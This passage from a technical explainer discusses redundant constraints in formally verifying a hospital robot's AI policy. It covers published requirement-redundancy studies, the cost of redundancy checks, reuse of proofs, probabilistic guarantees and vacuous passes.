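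Henkel and colleagues ran the tool on 22 requirement sets. Eleven are public, of which ten come from Bosch and one is a published exercise about a car's exterior lights and speed control. The other eleven are more recent, non-public industrial sets from the car sector. The tool had 15 minutes for each requirement and 24 hours for each set. The printed results for one of the recent sets do not add up, which leaves 21 usable sets.

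| Requirement sets | Requirements | Proved redundant | Share | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Bosch sets | 1,830 | 22 | 1.2% | 40 |
| Lights and speed control | 83 | 5 | 6.0% | 0 |
| dev-a to dev-e (five sets) | 388 | 3 | 0.8% | 0 |
| dev-f | 146 | 34 | 23.3% | 0 |
| dev-h | 254 | 11 | 4.3% | 5 |
| dev-i | 368 | 37 | 10.1% | 253 |
| dev-j (5 minutes per requirement) | 703 | 5 | 0.7% | 89 |
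| dev-k | 763 | 55 | 7.2% | 271 |

In the public sets, the tool proved 27 of 1,913 requirements redundant, or 1.4%, and timed out on 40. Even if all 40 were redundant, the share would be 3.5%. The share was higher in the ten usable recent sets, at 145 of 2,622 or 5.5%. Henkel and colleagues consider these sets more representative of how engineers now use the formal language.

An average is a poor guide to any particular set. The five sets dev-a to dev-e contain three redundant requirements in total, while dev-f alone has 34. Henkel and colleagues don't explain why dev-f has so many. Only 10 of its 146 requirements involve real time, so interacting deadlines are unlikely to be the main cause.

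The three largest recent sets, dev-i, dev-j and dev-k, all hit the 24-hour limit. Henkel and colleagues describe dev-i as close to a worst case for their tool, because system-wide clocks force the analyser to consider very long histories. They then reran all three sets with a 5-minute limit per requirement, so that the tool would at least attempt every one.

The repeat run suggests that redundancy is more common among the requirements without an answer than among those with one. On dev-k, the original run proved 55 requirements redundant without getting to 242 of the 763. The repeat run covered all 763 but proved only 34 redundant, so at least 21 of the original 55 must have timed out under the shorter limit. This is plausible because a single history is enough to show that a requirement is necessary, whereas a proof of redundancy has to rule out every history. The reported shares of redundant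 requirements for dev-i and dev-k are probably well below the true ones.

On the other hand, the counts overstate how many requirements an engineer could delete, because the tool's test, like any whole-set query, flags both members of a pair such as C1 and C8. If the 34 redundant requirements in dev-f were 17 pairs of duplicates, an engineer could delete only 17. The tool's reports don't show whether this is the case, because they flag a requirement as redundant without naming the requirements that entail it. Henkel and colleagues say the reports are still time-consuming to investigate for this reason.

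In the 2024 talk they announced work on automatic explanations and a journal paper on redundancy and vacuity. A later publication from the same university, Hauff's *A practical and complete method for detecting rt-inconsistencies in real-time requirements (artefact)* (2026), provides benchmark data on a different defect, in which requirements are consistent as a set but their deadlines can still lead to a situation where they cannot all be satisfied.

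### Rules from ethicists, lawyers and engineers

The rules that Feng and colleagues studied are closer to the hospital's constraints, since most of the people who wrote them were not engineers. The rules cover nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress, a drone system that treats tree diseases, a car that makes way for emergency vehicles, and a system that directs patients through an emergency department. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers worked in teams of two to five people per system and wrote 233 rules, 15 to 39 for each.

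Feng and colleagues' approach, N-Check, uses rules of the form "whenever A, then B". Such a rule requires a response if an event occurs, but can't state that the event does occur. To express a violation, they add a second kind of statement, called a *fact*, which asserts that at some point an event happens while a condition is true and a response follows or fails to follow.

Every rule has a matching fact that describes non-compliance. For the rule about opening the curtains within 30 minutes, the fact is that at some point a patient who is not underdressed asks for open curtains, and the curtains do not open within 30 minutes. N-Check then runs the usual redundancy test with this fact in place of "not r".

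The tool took less than a minute per system on a laptop, including its checks for conflicts and other problems. It found eight redundant rules, or 3.4% of the 233, in five of the nine systems. One or two other rules entailed each redundant rule, and comparing rules in pairs would have missed the cases that took two. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, meaning rules whose trigger cannot occur without breaking some rule.

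These numbers are probably lower than they would be for rules nobody had checked. Each team had met to review its rules by hand before anyone ran the tool, and Feng and colleagues attribute the absence of vacuous conflicts to this review. Several of the systems were also already prototypes or in use, and their developers had resolved many problems earlier. The teams later said they would have preferred to skip the manual review and use the tool straight away, which would have saved them at least 10 hours.

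The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them strictly separate from the tool's developers, but acknowledge that the rule writers' feedback may be biased. This matters more for the teams' verdict on whether the redundancies were useful than for the count, which a solver produced.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of the software, with an editor that catches typing errors and shorter explanations of the problems the software finds. It still checks for redundancy, but the test with four practitioners covered only rule conflicts and harmful behaviour that the rules fail to prevent, so it adds nothing to the count of eight.

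### Copied text and an aeroplane's landing

An older study of requirements in ordinary prose gives a larger figure. In *Can Clone Detection Support Quality Assessments of Requirements Specifications?*, which Henkel and colleagues cite, Jürgens and colleagues (2010) searched real requirements documents for duplicate text with methods programmers use to find copied code. They concluded that one should expect about 10% duplication if nobody takes precautions.

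This figure measures duplicated text, which is different from redundancy. A text comparison would show that C1 and C2 differ in a single number, but not that one entails the other. It would probably miss that C8 repeats C1, and it cannot detect a joint entailment like that of C5. It can also report duplication where there is no redundancy. If the hospital copied a paragraph about the east entrance and changed "east" to "west", nearly all the text would appear twice, but both paragraphs would still be necessary.

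Henkel and colleagues suggest that their own numbers are also lower because their requirements come from a safety domain and because engineers remove obvious duplicates when they translate prose into formulas. So 10% may be a reasonable guess for the documents that the parties hand in, and the lower percentages for the formulas given to a solver.

For avionics, Barnat and colleagues, some of whom worked at the aerospace company Honeywell, give an example in which the redundancy is easy to follow by hand. A requirements engineer wrote 13 statements about landing an aeroplane. Six of them are assumptions about the aeroplane and its surroundings, including these:

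- A1: The plane is on the ground only if its speed is at most 200 mph.
- A2: The plane will eventually land, and every landing ends with the plane on the ground.
- A3: Unless the plane is landing, it moves faster than 200 mph.
- A5: Whenever the plane is not landing, its height is not zero.
- A6: At any time, either the plane is faster than 200 mph or it eventually touches the ground.

A5 follows from A1 and A3. A plane that isn't landing is faster than 200 mph, and a plane that fast is not on the ground. A6 follows from A2 and A3, because a plane at 200 mph or less must be landing, and every landing ends on the ground. So two of the six assumptions are redundant, though no single assumption entails either of them. A reader could easily overlook the redundancy, since A5 is about height and A3 is about speed.

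The example doesn't show how common such overlaps are, because the engineer wrote the list to try out the method. Barnat and colleagues also ran their search for all minimal entailing sets on random formulas, with up to 15 formulas per set and 25 sets of each size. A set of 15 formulas has 245,760 combinations of one formula and a subset of the others. From 9 formulas upward, the algorithm needed on average less than 10% of the possible checks, and the proportion fell as the sets grew. The running time of their parallel search for minimal contradictory subsets still typically grew exponentially with the number of formulas. Finding every reason for a redundancy is therefore feasible for a group of related constraints, but probably not for a list of several hundred.

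### What the redundancy may be a sign of

When a solver shows that a constraint is redundant, the hospital should find out how the overlap arose before deleting the constraint, because some redundancies result from mistakes that deletion would hide.

Copying is a common source of redundancy. Henkel and colleagues cite defect data from a five-year Bosch project, which Langenfeld, Post and Podelski analysed in 2016. Copy-and-paste errors introduced redundancies in that project. Mixing up variables can leave a specification both redundant and incomplete. Suppose the hospital's fire officer wants the robot to stop when the fire alarm sounds or when there is smoke in its corridor. He copies C4, the alarm constraint, to write the smoke constraint, but forgets to replace *alarm* with *smoke*. The list now contains C4 twice. If an engineer deletes one copy, the list still has no constraint about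 smoke. If she asks the fire officer why C4 appears twice, he will notice the mistake.

Translating requirements into formulas can also create redundancy that isn't in the original wording, and Henkel and colleagues found some cases of this. If someone formalises the insurer's demand with the wrong distance or speed, the solver may correctly report that the resulting formula follows from the others. The hospital may then drop the insurer's demand, even though the solver never checked the demand as the insurer wrote it.

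Other redundancies are deliberate. According to Henkel and colleagues, a redundant requirement may be included for regulatory reasons, or because different stakeholders each want to see that the specification covers their own demand. They add that following safety practices sometimes makes redundancy unavoidable.

The teams in the N-Check study, by contrast, said that all eight of their redundancies were unintentional and unnecessary, and could have led to inconsistencies later. They mostly merged, deleted or refined the rules involved.

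These findings are compatible. In the N-Check study, a handful of people wrote each list together, so they lost nothing by merging two rules they all owned. A car manufacturer has to answer to regulators and customers who did not help write the other requirements. The hospital's eight parties are in a similar position to those regulators and customers.

Eight cases are also a small sample. If one redundancy in four were deliberate, there would still be a 10% chance of finding none among eight independent cases. Henkel and colleagues list possible reasons for intended redundancy but leave counting how often each applies to future work. Neither study shows what share of the 34 redundant requirements in dev-f was intended.

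### What happens when C1 changes

Deleting redundant constraints makes a list quicker to review and easier to change. Software standards have long treated redundancy as a threat to modifiability, though not as a defect in itself. In the hospital, C1 and C8 both limit the speed to 0.5 m/s near people. If the patients agree to raise their limit to 1.5 m/s and someone edits only C1, C8 will still hold the robot to 0.5 m/s, and somebody will have to work out why the edit had no effect.

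Deletion has the opposite, more dangerous problem. Suppose the hospital has run the deletion algorithm from C8 back to C1 and kept {C1, C3, C4, C6}, discarding the insurer's C2 because C1 entails it. A year later the patients complain that their medicines arrive late and agree to relax C1 to 1.5 m/s. The hospital edits C1, retrains the policy and verifies that all four remaining constraints hold.

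The new policy drives past a visitor at 1.4 m/s. This breaks the insurer's limit of 1 m/s and the staff union's limit of 0.5 m/s, and neither party has agreed to any change. The verifier can't detect these violations because both constraints were deleted from the list. The deletion was correct at the time, the patients were free to change their own constraint, and the verifier's results are correct for the constraints that remain.

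The outcome depends on which constraints were still in the list when C1 changed.

| Constraints still in the list besides the relaxed C1 | Highest speed near people that passes verification |
|---|---|
| neither C2 nor C8 | 1.5 m/s |
| C2 | 1 m/s |
| C2 and C8 | 0.5 m/s |

With C2 still in place, the relaxation also reverses the entailment. C2 now entails C1, because a robot that stays within a 1 m/s limit also stays within a 1.5 m/s limit.

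The same thing can happen without a change to a speed limit, for example to C5 if the nurses loosen C3, or to C7 if the hospital fits a faster motor. In each case, one party's change removes another party's protection.

### Skip the check and keep the constraint

Henkel and colleagues conclude that the people who maintain requirements have to know about redundancies, intended or not, so that they can manage them. The hospital can manage a redundant constraint by leaving it out of the verification run but keeping it in the list.

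All eight constraints then stay in the document, each with its author's name. The verifier proves only C1, C3, C4 and C6. For each of the other four, the hospital records which verified constraints or background facts entail it.

| Constraint | Author | Follows from | Check again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | insurer | C1 | anyone relaxes or withdraws C1 |
| C5 | building manager | C3 and C4 | anyone relaxes or withdraws C3 or C4 |
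| C7 | regulator | motor limit of 2 m/s | the robot gets a different motor |
| C8 | staff union | C1 | anyone relaxes or withdraws C1 |

The third column should list only constraints that the verifier proves. The whole-set queries do not guarantee this, because they justify C1 by C8 and C8 by C1. To avoid this circular reasoning, an engineer tests each skipped constraint again, against the verified ones alone, and copies the entry from the unsatisfiable core.

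A record stays valid when someone adds constraints or makes those in the third column stricter, since both changes only rule out more traces. The engineer has to repeat the query only when someone weakens or removes a constraint in the third column, or makes the skipped constraint stricter. For example, if the insurer lowers its limit from 1 m/s to 0.3 m/s, C1 no longer entails that limit.

When the patients relax C1 to 1.5 m/s, the record shows that C2 and C8 were skipped because of C1 and need rechecking. The solver now finds a trace that satisfies the verified constraints but breaks both C2 and C8, such as one where a robot passes a visitor at 1.2 m/s, so C1 no longer justifies skipping either. Since C8 is the strictest of the three, the hospital can verify C8 and skip C1 and C2. The hospital also learns, before it retrains anything, that relaxing C1 will have no effect unless the union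 and the insurer relax their constraints too.

The record also helps the insurer. If the hospital had deleted C2, the insurer's demand would be missing from the verification report. Instead, the report can include the explanation that C2 holds because C1 holds, and the insurer can check that reasoning without understanding the policy.

This works only if the proof of C1 succeeds. A policy that passes people at 0.8 m/s breaks C1 but still satisfies C2, so when C1 fails, the verifier has to check C2 separately. The same applies if the proof of C1 runs out of time. The looser constraint can then be worth having, because breaking only the patients' limit, by 0.3 m/s, is a different problem from breaking the insurer's limit too.

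Redundant constraints make a document longer, and eight constraints are easier to review than 800. If the same people wrote both versions of a constraint and agree that one was an oversight, as in the N-Check study, they may as well merge them. If the versions belong to different parties, the party that wrote a constraint should decide whether to delete it, and should know which other constraint it would then rely on and who can change that constraint.

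## How much verification work redundancy checks save

The hospital now verifies C1, C3, C4 and C6 and skips the other four constraints, which halves the number of verification runs. But the redundancy queries take solver time, and part of the saving disappears when a verified constraint fails.

### Two rules for reusing a verdict

Suppose that a set E of constraints entails a constraint r. Two rules then apply to every policy:

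- If every constraint in E holds, r holds. Every trace of the policy satisfies E, and every trace that satisfies E also satisfies r.
- If r fails, at least one constraint in E fails. The trace that breaks r can't satisfy all of E, so it is a counterexample to some member of E as well.

When r fails, an engineer can find the broken member of E without running the verifier again, by evaluating each member on the trace that broke r. Suppose the verifier reports a trace in which the alarm sounds and the robot keeps rolling for four steps, which breaks C5. If a stop command was active when the alarm sounded, the robot ignored it and C3 failed. If no stop command was active, C4 failed.

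These inferences do not work in reverse. If C1 fails, C2 may or may not hold. If C5 holds, C3 may still fail, because the robot may stop for fire alarms but ignore a nurse's stop command.

When C1, C3, C4 and C6 all hold, four runs settle all eight constraints. But if faulty wiring lets the alarm sound without a stop command, C4 fails and C3 no longer guarantees anything about alarms. The robot may still stop, for instance because it has a microphone and its policy reacts to the sound, but checking C5 now takes a separate run, which would otherwise be unnecessary.

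| Outcome of the four runs | Constraints still open | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C3 and C4 hold | none | 4 |
| C1 fails, C3 and C4 hold | C2 | 5 |
| C1 holds, C3 or C4 fails | C5 | 5 |
| C1 fails, and C3 or C4 fails | C2 and C5 | 6 |

Even the worst case takes six runs instead of eight. C7 never needs a run while the motor limit stands, and any trace that violates C1 also violates C8. A counterexample can also settle a constraint that is still undecided. For example, if the trace that violates C1 shows the robot passing a visitor at 1.3 m/s, it also violates C2, so it makes sense to evaluate every constraint on every counterexample before starting another run.

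### Which constraint to verify first

A policy that satisfies C1 also satisfies C2, and one that violates C2 also violates C1. Which constraint to verify first therefore depends on which of these results is more likely.

Let p₁ be the probability that C1 holds and p₂ the probability that C2 holds, and suppose that each run takes the same time. If the hospital starts with C1, it needs a run for C2 only if C1 fails, for an average of 2 − p₁ runs. If it starts with C2, it needs a run for C1 only if C2 holds, for an average of 1 + p₂ runs. Starting with C1 takes fewer runs on average when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1.

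For a mature policy with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.95, starting with C1 takes 1.1 runs on average, and starting with C2 takes 1.95. For an early prototype with p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.3, the averages are 1.9 and 1.3. So the hospital can expect fewer runs if it verifies the strictest constraints first when it expects the policy to pass, and the loosest first when it expects the policy to fail.

Verifying a jointly entailed constraint such as C5 first is rarely a good idea. If C5 holds, C3 and C4 both still need verification runs. If it fails, the counterexample usually violates only one of them, so the other still needs a run.

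### Looser constraints can be harder to prove

The calculation assumed that all runs take the same time. A looser constraint does not necessarily take less time to verify, even though it forbids less. Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)*.

A constraint on single states is *inductive* if no step of the system leads from a state that satisfies it to a state that breaks it. Model checkers can prove an inductive constraint quickly because they need to examine only the starting state and single steps. Suppose the robot starts at rest in a corridor where someone is always near. Its policy never raises a speed of 0.5 m/s or less above 0.5 m/s, but a defect makes it double any higher speed. The limit of 0.5 m/s is inductive. The limit of 1 m/s is not, because a robot at 0.8 m/s would satisfy it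 and then jump to 1.6 m/s. The robot never reaches 0.8 m/s, but to prove the looser limit a model checker has to establish this, in effect by proving the stricter one. Skipping the looser limit (C2) because the stricter one (C1) holds may therefore save the slower of the two runs.

Goldberg and colleagues turn this observation into a method that needs no redundancy queries. When the model checker tries to prove one constraint, it ignores every trace in which another constraint failed at an earlier step. If every constraint passes, they all hold without any assumption. This is because a violating trace would have a first step at which some constraint fails, and the attempt to prove that constraint would have found the trace.

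Any constraints that fail are the ones that can break before any other does, and Goldberg and colleagues recommend that engineers repair these first. The other constraints pass only conditionally. With the faulty alarm wiring, for example, C5 would pass because every trace that breaks C5 has already broken C4, so the building manager can't rely on that pass until C4 holds too.

The experiments used hardware designs from the 2012 and 2013 editions of a model-checking competition. For a design with 33 properties, proving each property separately without assumptions left 23 unsolved after seven hours. With the assumptions, the tool solved all 33 in 22 seconds and found two that can fail first. The gain was mostly small on designs where every property held.

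On those designs, reusing facts from earlier proofs mattered more. While proving a property, the model checker derives facts about which states the system can reach, and these facts remain true for the next property. On a design with 630 properties, the tool left 505 unsolved after ten hours when it discarded these facts, and solved all 630 in 1.9 hours when it kept them. Goldberg and colleagues suggest proving easy properties first to collect such facts, so the fastest order may differ from one based on entailment alone.

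### Dependencies across 1,620 models

Dureja and Rozier (2019) write in *Scalable Verification of Designs with Multiple Properties* that current verification tools do not make the best use of what properties have in common. Their 2018 algorithm, D³, applies the two rules above on a large scale. It is meant for engineers who compare many versions of a system and want a verdict on every property for every version. It works in three steps.

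1. It removes versions whose differences have no effect. If a setting for lift doors matters only to robots that use lifts, for example, there is no need to verify a robot without lift access once for each value of the setting.
2. It compares the LTL properties in pairs and records in a table which verdicts follow from which others. For each comparison it runs a model checker on a *universal model*, which can produce every possible trace. If even this model yields no counterexample to "φ₁ implies φ₂", then φ₁ entails φ₂.
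3. For each remaining version, it verifies the property whose verdict would settle the most others, fills in everything that follows, and repeats until no property is open.

Since D³ compares only pairs, it would miss joint entailments such as that of C5.

Dureja and Rozier also list the implication "if φ₁ is false, φ₂ is true" as useful. This is safe for a single trace but not for a verdict on a whole system. For example, every trace that breaks one of the statements "the robot never enters the lift" and "the robot enters the lift at least once" satisfies the other. But a policy that takes the lift on some days and the stairwell ramp on others fails both. An engineer who copies the method should therefore leave out any inference that one property holds because another failed.

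The main benchmark has 1,620 models of possible designs for NASA's NextGen air traffic control system and 191 LTL properties. D³ reduced the models to 1,028 and the properties to a median of 129 per model, and it was 4.0 times as fast as checking every property on every model. If all checks took the same time, these reductions would make verification only about 2.3 times as fast, so the checks that D³ skipped were probably slower than average. In the parts of the benchmark where every property held, the speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 9.4 times.

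Finding the dependencies between the properties took about three hours, and D³ became faster overall than the one-by-one method only after about 120 models, which suggests it saved roughly a minute and a half per model. A second benchmark had seven models of a Boeing wheel brake system with about 200 properties each. Finding the dependencies for one of these models took about 50 minutes, much longer than verifying all of its properties.

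Later research has tended to share work between similar properties instead of skipping entailed ones. Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Verification Scalability via Structural Grouping and Semantic Partitioning of Properties*, group properties with a similar structure and solve each group together. Guha Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MPBMC*, use a neural network that represents what each part of a circuit computes to form the groups. They warn that a randomly chosen group can take longer than its members would separately. On ten hardware designs, their method searched deeper in the same time, and the average gain per design ranged from 14% to 430%. But the averages apparently include only properties that gained, and the search settled none of the properties, because searching deeper without finding a counterexample doesn't prove that a property holds.

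### When a redundancy check pays for itself

The Boeing example shows that finding redundancies can cost more time than it saves. A short calculation gives the condition under which it doesn't.

Suppose there are n constraints, of which the redundancy check finds d that can be skipped. Each redundancy query takes time S, and each verification run takes time V. Verifying everything takes nV. Checking first takes nS for the queries and (n − d)V for the remaining runs. The check saves time if

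nS + (n − d)V < nV, which simplifies to dV > nS.

Redundancy checks save time only if V is more than n/d times S. If 1% of the constraints are redundant, a verification run has to take over 100 times as long as a redundancy query. If 25% are redundant, it has to take over four times as long.

Two of the car requirement sets that Henkel and colleagues analysed in 2024 show how far apart the results can be.

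| | dev-10 | dev-f |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements (n) | 699 | 146 |
| Found redundant (d) | 7 | 34 |
| Time for all queries (nS) | 819.2 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| Average time per query (S) | 70 seconds | 14 seconds |
| V must exceed | 117 minutes | 58 seconds |

Henkel and colleagues compared the requirements only with each other, so nobody knows V for these sets. Amir and colleagues' queries on neural networks give a rough idea of what V might be for an AI policy. Queries about two consecutive decisions usually took minutes, which would justify the check on dev-f but not on dev-10. Queries about twelve decisions usually took a few hours, which would justify it on both.

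These two sets are not extremes. On dev-c, dev-d and dev-e, the tool spent 67 minutes in total and found nothing, so no value of V would have recovered the time. Across all eleven public sets, it spent almost 30 hours finding 27 redundant requirements, or about 66 minutes for each.

Several facts about a project can shift the threshold.

If the 34 redundant requirements in dev-f were 17 equivalent pairs, d would be only 17 and the minimum V would be almost two minutes.

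Skipping a constraint also saves nothing if the constraints that entail it fail, as with C5. If this happens to half of the skipped constraints, the threshold for dev-10 doubles to almost four hours.

One redundancy check can serve many policies. If the hospital verifies k policies against the same constraints and world model, the condition becomes kdV > nS. The threshold for dev-10 then falls from 117 minutes to 12 with ten successive versions of a policy, and to nine seconds with 780 networks, as in the study by Amir and colleagues.

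The formula also assumes all runs take the same time, but in the Reluplex experiments one property took about thirty times as long as another. An engineer who can guess which runs will be slow should run the redundancy queries on those constraints and give each query a time limit well below the expected length of the run it might replace. V here covers only the verdict, and checking whether a pass is vacuous takes additional runs.

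A redundancy check that takes an hour more than it saves may still be worth running if it uncovers a copying error, like the fire officer's duplicated alarm constraint.

### Constraints on a single network decision

For some neural-network constraints, S is almost zero. They have the form "for every input in X, the output is in Y", where X is a set of situations and Y is the set of permitted outputs. Constraint (X₁, Y₁) subsumes (X₂, Y₂) if X₁ contains X₂ and Y₂ contains Y₁. Any input in X₂ is then also in X₁, so a network that satisfies the first constraint gives an output in Y₁, and therefore in Y₂.

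Suppose a network receives the distance to the nearest person and the robot's current speed, and outputs a new speed. The hospital has three constraints:

| | Distance to person | Current speed | Permitted new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 2 m/s | 0 to 0.5 m/s |
| N2 | 0.5 to 1.5 m | 0 to 1 m/s | 0 to 1 m/s |
| N3 | 0.5 to 2.5 m | 0 to 1 m/s | 0 to 1 m/s |

N1 subsumes N2 because both of N2's input ranges lie within N1's, and N1's output range lies within N2's. A program can establish this by comparing endpoints, which takes a negligible fraction of a second even for thousands of pairs. When S in the break-even condition is this small, finding even one redundant constraint justifies the check.

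N1 does not subsume N3, because N3 also covers people between 2 and 2.5 m away. A network that chooses 1.4 m/s when someone is 2.2 m away could satisfy N1 and break N3. But N1 implies N3 for distances up to 2 m, so the verifier has to examine only distances from 2 to 2.5 m, a quarter of N3's input range. If a further constraint limited the new speed to 0.8 m/s for distances from 2 to 3 m and current speeds up to 2 m/s, that constraint and N1 would together entail N3.

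Comparing endpoints works only if the sets are ranges like these. More complicated sets need a solver, and so do constraints like C3 that involve several decisions.

Many fast verifiers are *incomplete*. They calculate with a set larger than the network's true set of outputs, so they sometimes fail to prove a constraint that holds. If such a verifier can't prove or disprove N1, neither of the two rules applies. It may still succeed on N2, because a smaller range of inputs usually gives a tighter estimate of the outputs.

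### Reusing part of a proof

When N1 fails or times out, N2 needs its own run, but that run can still reuse work from N1. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies how to start a solver from its results on a different property. It notes that most current verifiers treat each task separately, so they discard this work.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse results from an earlier search. Their verifier fixes the phases of the network's ReLU units one at a time. When it finds that a combination, such as unit 3 active and unit 7 inactive, rules out any violation, it records the combination as a *conflict*. In later queries, a satisfiability solver uses the conflicts to discard branches of the search early.

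A conflict from N1 remains valid for N2. If no input in N1's range with these phases leads to a speed above 0.5 m/s, then no input in N2's smaller range with the same phases leads to a speed above 1 m/s. Elsaleh and colleagues prove this in general. Their definition looks different from the one above because their Y is the set of *undesired* outputs, which shrinks when the permitted set grows. Conflicts can be reused only from the stricter constraint to the looser one, which is another reason to begin with N1. Reported speed-ups are up to 1.9 times, in tasks such as finding the largest change to an input that leaves a network's answer unchanged. Reuse saves far less time than skipping a run, but it applies when skipping is impossible.

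Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, look for subsumption inside the network. An incomplete verifier passes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and represents it after each layer as a box, with one interval per unit. Suppose the verifier has shown that everything in a box after layer 2 leads to a permitted output. It can store that box as a *template*. If a later query's box after layer 2 fits inside the template, the query is proved, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

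Das and colleagues derive their own break-even condition. Let L be the number of layers, k the layer with the templates, m the number of templates, r the number of queries and ρ the share of queries that fit a template. Reuse saves time if

ρ(L − k)/L > λm/r + c.

Here λ is the time needed to build one template and c the time needed to compare a query with all of them, both as multiples of the time needed to verify one query in full. Suppose a network has seven layers and four templates after layer 2, with 400 queries, λ = 20 and c = 0.01. If half the queries fit a template, reuse saves an average of 0.36 full verifications per query and adds 0.21, so verification becomes about 17% faster. If only a fifth fit, reuse saves 0.14 and still adds 0.21, so verification takes about 7% longer than without reuse.

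In the experiments by Das and colleagues, the share of queries that fit a template varied widely. A unit is unstable for a query if its interval includes both positive and negative values. A template has to allow for every unit that is unstable in any query it covers, so it soon becomes too coarse to prove anything if different queries make different units unstable. So Das and colleagues built a tool that samples a few queries in advance and drops the templates if they are unlikely to help. On average, the tool was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method. The experiments concerned changes to image pixels, and all queries about one image had the same permitted outputs, so the results provide little evidence about constraints written by different parties.

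### When a guarantee is only probable

Exact proofs are infeasible for many policies, so engineers sometimes prove a weaker claim, such as "C1 holds on at least 99% of traces". If C1 entails C2, the same bound applies to C2, but the proof doesn't guarantee a higher one.

If C1 holds on at least 99% of traces, C2 does too, because every trace that satisfies C1 satisfies C2. But the insurer may require 99.9% for its looser limit, since a robot that passes someone at more than 1 m/s can do more harm. The result for C1 doesn't establish that C2 meets this threshold, because the 1% of traces that break C1 could all contain a robot moving at 1.2 m/s, which would break C2 too. A logically redundant constraint can therefore need its own verification run if it must hold with a higher probability.

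A constraint that several others jointly entail has a weaker guarantee than they do. If C3 and C4 each hold on 99% of traces, up to 2% of traces break at least one of them, so C5 is guaranteed only on 98%. The true figure may be higher, because a robot that ignores a stop command when there is no alarm breaks C3 but not C5. To guarantee C5 on 99% of traces in this way, the hospital would need C3 and C4 to hold on 99.5% each. If ten constraints that each hold on 99% of traces jointly entail another, the guarantee for that one falls to 90%.

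The loss comes from combining separate results, and the hospital can often avoid it by counting violations on a single set of traces. Suppose it simulates 299 independent traces and finds no violation of C3 or C4. No trace can have broken C5 either. The hospital can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that each of the three constraints holds on at least 99% of traces, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If it tested C3 and C4 in separate simulations instead, it could conclude only that C5 holds on at least 98% of traces, and with only 90% confidence, since either result could be wrong.

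Redundancy checks save little when guarantees are based on simulation, because evaluating one more constraint on existing traces takes almost no compute. Raising the threshold adds much more work. The insurer's 99.9% threshold would require 2,995 traces without a violation, ten times as many as a 99% threshold.

### What a change makes out of date

The hospital will retrain its policy, and its constraints and world model will change. Each kind of change affects the entailments and verdicts differently.

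| Change | Entailments to recompute | Passes to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | none | all |
| New constraint | none, but test whether the new one is redundant | none, but verify the new one unless it is redundant |
| Constraint relaxed or withdrawn | those that rely on it | none |
| Constraint made stricter | those that show it to be redundant | its own |
| World model allows more traces | those that rely on the changed fact | all |
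| World model allows fewer traces | none | none |

Retraining the policy does not change which constraints entail others, because the redundancy queries do not involve the policy. The hospital can repeat the same four runs on the new policy and reuse the record for the other constraints, so a slow redundancy check can still be worthwhile for a policy that changes every month.

Relaxing C1 is harmless for the policy already in use, because the hospital has proved that this policy stays at or below 0.5 m/s near people. Only a retrained policy can break C2 and C8, so the engineer should recompute the affected entailments before the next training run and record which version of C1 the old proof covered.

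A change to the world model needs more care. If the hospital adds doors through which people can step in front of the robot, more traces become possible, and C1 may now fail. All earlier passes are out of date, including those of the skipped constraints. The entailments still hold, because none of them depends on where people can appear. The engineer can check this in the unsatisfiable cores, which contain every background fact the solver used.

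If the hospital fits a slower motor and nothing else changes, fewer traces are possible and all earlier passes remain valid. Constraints that failed may now hold, so they are worth checking again. New redundancies may also appear. With a motor limit of 0.5 m/s, for example, C1 and C8 would follow from the world model, and the hospital could drop another run. Missing a new redundancy wastes time but does not weaken any guarantee. The engineer should still repeat the consistency check, because a more restrictive world model can rule out every trace that satisfies all the constraints.

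Many changes make some traces possible and others impossible, as when a new motor is faster but slower to brake. The safe course is to treat such a change as one that allows more traces. The verifier may still be able to reuse parts of its earlier work. Dureja and Rozier, in *Incremental design-space model checking via reusable reachable state approximations*, reuse a model checker's approximations of one model's reachable states when checking related models.

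## When a policy satisfies a constraint only trivially

Suppose the verifier returns "holds" for all four constraints the hospital still has to verify. One of them, C6, requires the robot to leave the lift within 5 steps when a wheelchair user calls it. C6 holds only because the policy never enters the lift. It would also hold for a policy that never enters the lift but would stay there forever if it did.

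To find out whether a pass is trivial, an engineer has to run further checks on the same policy.

### From antecedent failure to vacuity

Logicians call the "if" part of a conditional its antecedent, so when a constraint passes because its trigger never occurs, engineers call the result an *antecedent failure*. The term goes back to Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994).

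An engineer can test C6 for antecedent failure by using the model checker to find out whether the robot is ever in the lift while a wheelchair user calls it. But a constraint can hold trivially for other reasons, and some constraints have no trigger. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh therefore proposed a more general definition in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), which they expanded into a journal article in 2001. Their definition uses *subformulas*, which are parts of a formula that are themselves formulas.

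- A subformula *does not affect* a constraint in a given system if replacing it with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged.
- A constraint passes *vacuously* in a system if it holds there and at least one of its subformulas does not affect it.

C6 can pass vacuously for this policy and non-vacuously for the next one, because the definition refers to a particular system. The hospital has to repeat the check whenever it retrains the policy.

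Taken literally, the definition requires infinitely many replacements. Beer and colleagues showed that one replacement is enough for a limited class of formulas, in which they designate one part to replace. In a constraint like C6, that part is the response. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999), Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a much richer language and to every subformula.

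### Why one replacement is enough

A subformula has positive *polarity* if it lies under an even number of negations and negative polarity if it lies under an odd number. An arrow counts as one negation for whatever is on its left, because A → B means the same as ¬A ∨ B. In C1, G (near → v ≤ 0.5), the trigger *near* therefore has negative polarity and the response v ≤ 0.5 has positive polarity.

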